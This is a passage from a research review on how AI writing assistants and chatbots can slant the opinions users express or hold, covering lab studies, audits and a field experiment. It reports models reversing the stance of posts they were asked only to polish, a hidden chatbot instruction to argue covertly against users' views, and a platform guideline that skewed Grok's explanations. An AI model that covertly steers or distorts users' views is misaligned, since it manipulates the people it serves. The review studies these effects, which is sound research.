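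### More extreme or more neutral?

Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes writers seem more extreme. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, however, heavy users of AI more often wrote essays that took no side. Both findings could be right, because the models had different information.

In the British study, the model's input always showed which side the writer was on. In the American one, a person could paste in the question, ask for an essay, and leave the position to the model. Suppose two people would each rate their agreement with a statement at 70 out of 100. One gives an assistant their reasons, and readers place the resulting paragraph at 75, which exaggerates the person's opinion. The other gives it only the question and gets an essay that weighs both sides. Readers place that essay at 50, so the person's opinion has been lost.

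In the British results, AI made writers seem more extreme mainly when it worked from bullet points, rather than from a numerical rating or a finished paragraph. A list of reasons shows which side someone is on, but not how strongly they feel or what doubts they have, so a model that turns it into prose may well leave the doubts out. A rating of 60 at least shows that the writer is only mildly in favour.

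The topics probably contributed too. It is natural to answer "yes" or "no" to a proposal such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, but "it depends" when asked whether money leads to happiness. The measures also differed. Human readers rated the British paragraphs on a scale, which can capture a shift from mild to strong support. GPT-4o sorted the American essays into three categories, so mild and strong support counted the same. The British study also compared two texts for the same person, which avoids the problem that people who choose to rely on AI may differ from those who don't.

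A single experiment could test this explanation. Researchers would ask all participants for their opinions on the same questions, then randomly choose whether the assistant received the participant's opinion or only the question. The same readers would rate all the texts. If the explanation is right, the texts should be more extreme than the writers' own when the assistant received the opinion, and less extreme when it received only the question.

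### The writers' own views

These studies measured texts and the impressions readers formed from them. With one partial exception, they did not test whether the writers' attitudes changed. The persuasion experiment measured the attitudes of readers, not writers.

The exception is the restaurant study, in which Arnold and colleagues asked people to rate each restaurant before and after reviewing it. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after a review written with positive suggestions and by 0.10 after one written with negative suggestions. The difference of 0.17 stars was not statistically significant. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.44, so the suggestions could have had no effect on people's opinions of the restaurants or quite a large one.

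For the newer assistants, the closest thing to evidence is that British writers said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own did. The AI's paragraph may have expressed what they already thought, or reading a fluent, confident version of their opinion may have made them more confident of it. They had rated their agreement with each proposal before seeing the AI's paragraph. Asking for the same rating again afterwards, and comparing any change with that of people who had only written their own paragraph, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

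## Audits of models and platform features

An audit tests a system without human participants. Researchers give it inputs they control, such as the same post with two different instructions, and measure its outputs. In one audit, Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise old student essays. Researchers can repeat a request thousands of times, so they can find a slant that no single user could notice. An audit can't show whether a writer would accept the output or come to believe it.

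A simple way to audit a model is to ask it to write about an issue without telling it which side to take. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 templates for writing requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, and tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of 1,000 templates. Each model took the same position in at least half of its texts on at least 70% of the issues, counting "neutral" as a position. GPT-4o mini consistently wrote for or against 111 of the issues. Some of these, such as domestic violence, are hardly controversial, but most of the 212 are. The biases were very similar across models. *IssueBench* also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and all eight were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

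### Editing posts that already take a side

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether models still slant text when the user has already stated an opinion, which leaves the models less freedom. They asked nine models to improve or polish human-written Twitter posts, or to make them more engaging. The posts were about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In another task, the models turned one-sentence arguments into posts on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty. A standing instruction told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

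Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The directional bias is the edited text's score minus the original's, averaged over posts from both sides. Suppose one writer supports a policy and scores 0.70, and another opposes it and scores 0.30. After editing, the supporter sounds more convinced, at 0.85, and the opponent sounds less convinced, at 0.35. The changes are +0.15 and +0.05, so the directional bias is +0.10. If the model had instead made both sound more convinced, moving them to 0.85 and 0.15, the changes would cancel out and the directional bias would be zero.

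Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, had a statistically significant bias on all six Twitter topics. It moved posts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, though some of their biases were too small to distinguish from chance.

The models may partly have been making posts more positive, since a partisan slant would hardly favour both Clinton and Trump. The phone keyboard in the restaurant study similarly suggested more praise than reviewers wrote. A shift towards positivity could also explain the exception, because many of the atheist posts attacked religion. Gemma rewrote one that read "Jesus is not dead , he wasn't real" as a cheerful post that began "Jesus' story continues to inspire and challenge us today" and was no longer atheist.

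The main analysis left out edited posts that ended up on the opposite side, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to share them. Such reversals were common on some topics. The table gives the percentage of posts that changed sides for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the audit. The death penalty figures come from the drafting task.

| Topic | Gemma, against to for | Gemma, for to against | Luna, against to for | Luna, for to against |
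|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

Some reversals are obvious. Given a post with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder", a small Llama model returned one with "#ProChoice", and a Ministral model given a post with "#climatechangehoax" returned one with "#ClimateAction". Luna reversed posts much less often than Gemma, but it still turned nearly one in five anti-feminist posts into feminist ones, by the software's count. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference. The larger Gemma and Llama models reversed fewer anti-feminist posts than the smaller ones, but the larger Qwen model reversed more.

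Including the reversals did not change the overall pattern. It is less certain that writers would actually reject them, since people in the British study of AI-written paragraphs seldom changed the AI's text. A writer would probably notice "#ProChoice", but might miss a subtler reversal in a long post. Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulate how these biases could spread through a social network, but the audit involved no writers and gives no evidence that anyone changed their mind.

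### What the scores can miss

The scores come from five classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Each measures how closely a text resembles the average human-written post on either side. The score is the classifier's confidence that the text is in favour, which isn't quite the same as how strongly the writer feels. In one post, a Clinton supporter asked her campaign to stop emailing and added that they were still voting for her. A Qwen model's version said the writer "can't wait" to vote for her, and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. The writer sounds keener in the second version, but the score may also have risen just because that version was easier to classify.

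Together, the classifiers matched human labels on 82% to 93% of the human-written texts, depending on the topic. They were least accurate on feminism, the topic with the most reversals. Random errors would produce false reversals in both directions, so they can't easily explain why 61% of posts moved one way and 0.4% the other.

A consistent error would be harder to spot. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) found that polishing makes rude and toxic messages read as milder. If opponents of feminism tend to write more rudely than its supporters, the classifiers might mistake a politer version of the same objection for a supportive post and record a change of opinion when only the tone had changed.

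Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their measure by telling Gemma to support conservative or liberal views before it edited the posts. The bias moved in the expected directions, and strongly conservative instructions weakened or reversed the bias in favour of abortion. The scores therefore respond to opinion, but an error caused by politeness could be present under every instruction, so this check can't show that a score of zero means no bias. Human readers could settle this by judging the original and edited posts without knowing which was which, and the researchers recommend involving people in future work.

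The posts date from 2016, and most of the models are small ones that anyone can download. Luna's lower reversal rates suggest that the results for the small models may overstate the bias of the assistants most people use now.

### How X explains a post about abortion

A slant can also come from a platform's instructions to the model. On X, the "Explain this post" feature uses the chatbot Grok to give readers background on a post. The feature affects reading rather than writing, but it raises the same problem because the company chooses instructions that users don't normally see.

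Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature because X had published its instructions. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts that were still online, each from a different account, and had Grok 4.1 Fast explain every post five times. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers defined support bias as the probability that a claim supports a pro-life post minus the probability that a claim supports a pro-choice one. They estimated it at 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38), which implies that about 59% of claims about pro-life posts supported them. Grok also showed a small bias of 0.04 in how often it contradicted the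 two sides.

The instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the researchers repeated the test with each one removed in turn. Only one guideline made a clear difference to both biases: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects.) Adding this guideline to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant.

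The posts stayed the same when the guideline changed, so differences between them can't explain the effect of adding it, even if the pro-life posts contained more claims that Grok could back up. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may have had no view on the subject in mind. Its effect on other topics could be quite different.

GPT-5.4's labels are a weaker point. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that models' judgements of political stance sometimes changed when a sentence was reworded without changing its meaning. If the guideline made Grok's phrasing blunter, GPT-5.4 might have labelled some neutral claims as taking a side. That would help explain the drop in neutral claims, but it would not explain as well why the extra claims were pro-life. The sample was also small, at 78 posts, and covered only one topic.

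### When everyone could see the slant

In May 2025, Grok's users discovered a slant in its answers for themselves within hours. When a baseball podcast asked the chatbot about a player's statistics, the answer turned to "white genocide" in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). A South African court had found in February that claims of such a genocide were not true, as Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) noted. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reported that the change had bypassed the usual review and that users had shared screenshots of the replies.

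This slant had nothing to do with the questions, so a single screenshot was enough to show that something was wrong. The guideline in "Explain this post", however, produced relevant claims about abortion, and a reader who saw three that supported a pro-life post would have had no reason to suspect anything. Even though the guideline was public, finding the bias required comparing hundreds of explanations.

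### The companies' own tests

AI companies have begun publishing tests of political bias, mostly of how a model answers questions or argues a case. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side or escalating the user's language. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models.

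OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and computer code, so it doesn't measure how often a political text is biased. The published test includes no tasks in which the model edits a user's text.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests tasks closer to writing assistance. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released it as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as a request for an essay defending the Democrats' approach to healthcare and another for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model counts as even-handed if its responses to both are equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%,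 GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, but GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of a sample. The tasks that Anthropic lists include essays, stories and jokes, but not edits to a user's own text.

A model could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still soften one side's posts when asked to polish them. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether bias in what models write is related to bias in how they edit by having models complete sentences beginning "Regarding [topic], I believe that". The opinions in those statements had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' editing biases.

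A correlation of 0.41 means that a model's stated opinion accounts for about 17% (0.41 squared) of the variation in its editing bias. The estimate is also imprecise because it covers only five models and six topics. Even if those 30 combinations were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.67. On atheism, stated opinion was misleading, because the models described it favourably but tended to edit posts against it. Tests of stated opinion can therefore give some indication of editing bias, but they can't rule it out.

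The task matters in other work too. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), two Gemma 3 models summarised a balanced set of news articles, and over 60% of their output leaned right. In the editing audit, a Gemma 3 model made posts more favourable to feminism and abortion. The two studies measured slant differently, but describing Gemma as simply left-wing or right-wing would still be risky.

Even a test of writing may miss differences in tone. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to praise or criticise matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had GPT-5.5 check whether the two responses used the same caveats, emphasis and standards of proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 91% and 90% on Anthropic's public test, but about 40% on this one. The scales aren't equivalent, since a judge with a list of 38 faults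 will find more to object to, but a high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

Phan and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast treated the two sides more consistently than the other leading commercial models they tested. But when Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the same model with X's published instructions, a single guideline gave its explanations a pro-life slant. A company could therefore publish a good score for its model and still sell a slanted product built on it.

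Researchers could adapt Anthropic's paired design to editing. They would collect posts on opposite sides that readers judge to be equally strong, run each through the product with its usual instructions, and have new readers rate the original and edited versions on a scale from against to in favour. If editing left one side's posts stronger than the other's, the product would have a directional bias, regardless of how the model answers when asked for its opinion.

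## A field experiment on covert persuasion in everyday use

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla gave people a chatbot with a known slant to use for eight weeks in the summer of 2026, then measured their opinions. The software was a general chatbot, not a writing assistant, so the results are indirect evidence about writing assistants.

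### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The researchers built a platform with web search, file uploads and voice, much like commercial platforms, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent the first four weeks using it for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

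For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It was supposed to do this only when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or something similar, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the same chatbot without the instruction. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

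Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, which should have made persuasion easier. To check that their two models could persuade people, they ran a separate survey experiment, in which a single conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

At the end of the eight weeks, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The hidden instruction had shifted opinion toward the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This result is borderline under the more usual two-sided test, but the researchers count it as statistically significant because they had registered a one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued.

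The group of 632 then had one conversation, inside the final survey, with a chatbot that argued openly against their views. This moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument. The researchers also counted answers to a question about payments of $1,500 a month as votes on a ballot proposal. The open conversation moved that vote by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the covert argument.

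### Why the effect was small

Only 60% of people with the slanted chatbot had even one conversation that mentioned basic income, so many never saw an argument about it. The subject came up in just 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of people had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then gave everyone on the platform a daily economics story and a list of suggested conversation topics, which nearly doubled that share.

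Suppose the hidden instruction could influence people only through those mentions. Then the 40% who never met one did not move at all, and the average of 0.034 came entirely from the other 60%:

0.60 × (effect per exposed person) + 0.40 × 0 = 0.034,

which gives 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations per exposed person.

The assumption could be wrong, because the instruction also told the model to "gently guide the conversation" toward its side, which might have slanted answers about taxes or automation that never named basic income. If so, some of the 40% changed their views too, and 0.057 is too high. Velez and colleagues did a similar calculation but counted only people who had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068. Even that is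 less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the topic explains only part of the difference.

The arguments were also short. In a typical conversation where the slanted chatbot raised basic income, the sentences naming the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably also widened the gap. People answered the survey right after the open conversation, whereas someone with the slanted chatbot might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. In the day before the final survey, about a quarter of respondents had a conversation that offered an opening for the topic. Among them, the effect was 0.099, or 0.14 after adjusting for exposure, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Among everyone with an opening in the past week, the unadjusted effect was 0.059. The analysis was unplanned, and people who chat about money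 the day before a survey may be unusual, but the pattern is what one would expect if each argument's influence faded within days.

Hearing more arguments did not seem to make people more persuaded. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot to make an argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings met 2.4 times as many arguments as the third with the fewest (1.87 conversations against 0.78), but were no more persuaded. This test is weak, though. If the effect had been proportional to the number of arguments, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which even the whole experiment could barely detect, and this comparison uses only part of the sample.

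Participants who used the slanted chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and slightly more inclined to persuade than users of the unslanted chatbot rated theirs, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, and were a little less willing to keep using it. Their trust in it and their actual use did not measurably change. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to push harder to have much influence, and would then lose customers. The researchers had warned participants that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

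A slanted writing assistant might carry less of this risk because an inline suggestion can keep to the writer's subject, whereas the chatbot had to bring up basic income in a conversation about something else. In the laboratory experiments, most people thought such suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

### How long a shift lasts

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a smaller test in which the topic was sure to come up. They randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot that argued social media is good for mental health or to one that gave a balanced account, and paid them to discuss the subject. In a survey that week, the first group's answers were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101, about 60% as large. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks. By the ninth week it was 0.03, too small to distinguish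 from zero.

The chatbot changed some beliefs more than others. Agreement that "scientists agree that social media is harmful for mental health" fell by 0.19 standard deviations and was still about 0.1 lower eight weeks later. Agreement that social media does more good than harm rose by only 0.07 at first, and there was no clear difference in the later surveys. People may have changed their minds about the evidence without much changing their overall opinion of social media. The researchers did not preregister this test, and between a third and a half of the participants skipped any given survey.

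This side experiment is more like the slanted-assistant experiments than the main one is, because all its participants dealt with the topic. Its immediate effect is also close to the roughly 0.2 standard deviations that Jakesch and colleagues found. But its participants read a chatbot's replies instead of writing their own text, so the reasons for the shift may differ.

We don't know whether the shift on basic income lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect was already so small. For open persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the social media test, 60% remained after three weeks, though that estimate is imprecise.

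There is no such estimate for writing assistants. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that the researchers who ran the social media experiment were looking into how long the effect lasts, but their later experiments did not measure this. If the effect fades as it did with the chatbot, little of it would remain two months after writing a single essay.

### How often people meet the topic

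Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because they guarantee a political conversation that people would seldom have with AI otherwise. AI can persuade people once they are talking to it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found it more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. But on the field experiment's platform, only 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration. The midterm elections came up in only 0.7%, though they were weeks away.

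Other records of chatbot use give similar figures. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week were about elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, political, policy or social issues came up in about 10% of conversations, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that state primaries raised the share of political conversations by about 20%.

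In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. That doubt is reasonable for open campaigns, which leave visible traces, but it applies less to covert slants. Even Velez and colleagues, who knew exactly what their chatbot was doing, needed thousands of randomly assigned participants to find the effect.

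The argument from rarity applies less well to inline suggestions. A chatbot set up to promote a view needs a relevant moment in the conversation, and the model in the field experiment usually didn't use such moments. A writing assistant doesn't need one, because the writer has already chosen the subject and the software offers text at every pause. Someone who writes a post about basic income with a slanted assistant will almost certainly see the arguments it favors.

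Still, most everyday writing is not political, and even when people discuss politics with chatbots, most aren't asking for help with writing. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Of users' political messages, 65% asked for information and 13% asked for help with writing. Zu defines politics broadly, to include even a letter of complaint to a public agency. The records also leave out what people type into email or social media, where inline suggestions appear, so we don't know how often people would use a writing assistant when writing about a given issue.

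In the laboratory, a slanted assistant shifted the opinions of people who wrote about an issue by 0.2 standard deviations. If it had the same effect in everyday use, roughly 17% of all users would have to write about that issue during the eight weeks to match the chatbot's average of 0.034 across all users (0.034 ÷ 0.2). If 40% of the effect had faded by the time of the survey, the share would be 28%. Either share seems far too high for basic income. If 2% of users wrote about it, the average shift would be at most 0.004.

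Even when the average effect is this small, the effect on a few people can be larger, and the few who write about an issue may matter more than most. But they are probably also harder to influence. Velez and colleagues note that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, and their attitudes are the hardest to change, so 0.2 may be too high for them.

A slant across many issues would reach more people than one confined to basic income. The audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues suggests that a broad slant is also more realistic, since a single model shifted posts on all six of the audit's Twitter topics. But a broad slant gives outside auditors more chances to find it.

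### Writing assistants outside the laboratory

No published study appears to have tracked the attitudes of people who used a slanted writing assistant in daily life. The closest field evidence is about texts rather than attitudes. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examines a tool on Change.org that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The site launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. The researchers compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same period, assuming that all four would otherwise have followed the same trend.

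The researchers estimate that the tool generated more than half of the petitions written by people who had access to it. The median petition length rose by 54 words from a baseline of 110, and the vocabulary became more complex. The average similarity between pairs of petitions rose by 23%. Independent raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive than earlier ones.

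Yet the share of petitions that received a comment within a month fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. Raters saw the large change in the text as an improvement, but it brought no detectable gain in support from real readers. Laboratory ratings of persuasiveness may therefore be a poor guide to a text's effect in practice.

Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked local detail, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people did less to promote a petition they didn't feel was their own. The last possibility is relevant to latent persuasion because self-perception theory requires writers to infer their own opinions from the draft, and they have less reason to do so if they feel little ownership of it. But the researchers did not survey the writers, and the writers had picked causes they already supported.

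*Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people through a single session of writing with a language model. Their trust in the model generally rose, while their confidence in their own ability tended to fall. Those who lost confidence were more likely to edit passively and felt less like the author. If the same thing happens over months, people might accept more suggestions, which would increase a slant's influence on their own views, but identify less with those suggestions, which would reduce it.

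*Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes why these effects are hard to measure. Controlled trials can isolate a cause, but they usually last only weeks, and people behave differently when they know researchers are logging what they do. Field studies capture ordinary behaviour but make its causes harder to isolate. The staggered launch on Change.org partly addressed this problem. A company introducing a writing assistant country by country could use the same approach to study attitudes, surveying users before the launch, soon after it and again some months later.

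## Measuring drift across a whole population

If an assistant slants a million posts, it may change the minds of readers who have never used it. A company that surveyed only its own users would miss this. Researchers looking for drift, a gradual change in the opinions that many people express or hold, have mostly used large text collections and mathematical models. The collections can show how much writing AI helped produce, and the models can show how far a small slant might spread, but neither measures what people believe.

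### Estimating AI's share from word counts

It is hard to tell whether a model wrote a particular sentence, but easier to detect model use across thousands of texts, because models overuse certain words. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 such words through 1,194,287 papers. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to estimate how often people would have used the word without AI. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the earlier trend predicted 33%.

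That gap of 17 percentage points understates AI's share, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let β be the share of abstracts written with AI's help, q the share that contain the word, and h and a the shares among unassisted and AI-assisted abstracts. Then

q = (1 − β)h + βa, so β = (q − h) ÷ (a − h).

Nobody can observe *a* directly, but it can't be more than 1. Setting *a* to 1 gives the lowest possible β, 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25%.

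A single word gives only a weak minimum for the share of papers written with AI help. Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers containing any word from a longer list, and chose the list that gave the highest minimum without too much statistical error. If nearly every AI-assisted paper contains a word from the list, the minimum is close to the true share. By this method, AI had helped write or edit 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by December 2025. A paper counts if AI helped with any part of it, so 89% is not the share of text that AI wrote or edited. In random passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

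*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an older method that treats a collection as a mixture of human and AI-modified documents and finds the proportions that fit best. This method requires a sample of AI text for comparison, and the result depends heavily on which model and prompt produced the sample. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies of the same computer science abstracts that estimated the AI-modified share at 35% and 18%.

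In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) tested the mixture method on papers from 2021, when the correct estimate was practically zero. The average estimate was 4.4%. It reached 17% in economics and management and in the arts and humanities, where people already favoured words that models later overused. Giving each country and field its own benchmark made the estimates more even, but the average stayed at 4% to 5%. Holzwarth and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing papers with the earlier trend, but they must assume the trend would have continued.

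### People who pick up the words

That assumption is the main weakness of word counts, because language changes on its own and people can copy AI's phrasing without using AI to write.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that people were copying AI's vocabulary in unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in text. They compared each AI-favoured word with a blend of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts about 44% more often than expected from the comparison. Its use later fell to 15% below the expected level, around the time it became notorious as a sign of AI. Use of "boast" and "meticulous" stayed elevated.

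In an experiment by the same team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, also studied podcasts. Twenty AI-associated words became about 23% more common on average after 2022, while their synonyms hardly changed. The study compares only two periods, so it can't show whether the words were already becoming more common. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a similar contrast in news text, though journalists may simply have used AI to write it.

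Copying can change the estimates a good deal. If people writing without AI now use "these" in 40% of abstracts instead of 33%, the minimum for AI's share falls from 25% to 17% (0.10 ÷ 0.60). If people instead avoid words that sound like AI, the method underestimates AI's share. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small compared with that of direct editing, and cite a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI for writing help.

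### The web

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used a detector instead of word counts in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). They sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector, a model trained to distinguish human from AI text, scored each page from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any page that scored 0.2 or above. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold. The rate was about one in ten for .com addresses and one in a hundred for .edu and .gov.

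Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, probably by mistake, which is a small error next to 10%. It is less dependable for single pages. It agreed with a commercial detector from the same company on 96% of pages, but because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 90%, based on the reported statistics.

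Bestvater and colleagues also found that em dashes have become about twice as frequent since 2023. Words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", became slightly less common in 2026 even as the share of flagged pages grew. Newer models may be part of the reason, since Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than its predecessors did. Anyone who tracks AI's share with a list of words will therefore have to keep revising the list.

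### More uniform writing

AI could also make people's writing more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) scored the complexity of more than 880,000 texts and measured how widely the scores varied. After ChatGPT's release, the variation declined among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts.

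The abstracts were already becoming less varied before ChatGPT existed. Their variation then began to fall almost three times as fast, and this acceleration is better evidence of AI's influence than the decline itself. In the abstracts and the Reddit stories, months with more AI-flagged text also tended to come before drops in variation. The news articles showed no reliable link between the two.

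The study's best-known figure, a fall of 21% to 50% in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a controlled test in which three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, so it does not describe the internet. Variance fell in most combinations of model, instruction and text, but it rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. How much AI has reduced variation in everyday writing depends on how many people use it and what they use it for.

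People's wording can change without their opinions changing. Sourati and colleagues compared original texts with AI rewrites, and 87% of the comparisons scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a computer measure of similarity in meaning. But software they trained to guess writers' political party from their texts labelled Republicans as Democrats more often after the rewriting. Someone who tracked public opinion with such software could report a shift to the left when people had only begun using AI to polish their writing.

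### AI-written peer reviews

Peer reviews come closer to measuring opinion because each one ends in a score. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference that, by their account, had banned AI-written reviews. A detector classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers with one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review, so differences between papers can't explain differences between the two sets of reviews.

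AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for human ones. The paper's abstract gives the gap as a full point, but these averages differ by 0.30. If AI caused the whole gap, it would have raised the average score across the conference by only 0.06, since it wrote about a fifth of the reviews. The criteria differed more than the scores. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results.

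Reviewers who let a model write for them may have been more lenient, or less expert, to begin with. A randomised experiment at another conference, ICML 2026, avoids that problem. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on AI or to a policy that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text. The average scores under the two policies were 3.31 and 3.32, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when the policy allowed AI.

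The two results are compatible because the ICML policy did not let AI judge the papers. Limited AI help seems not to have changed reviewers' verdicts. We still don't know whether reviewers who hand over the whole task end up endorsing verdicts they would not have reached themselves.

### How a small slant could spread

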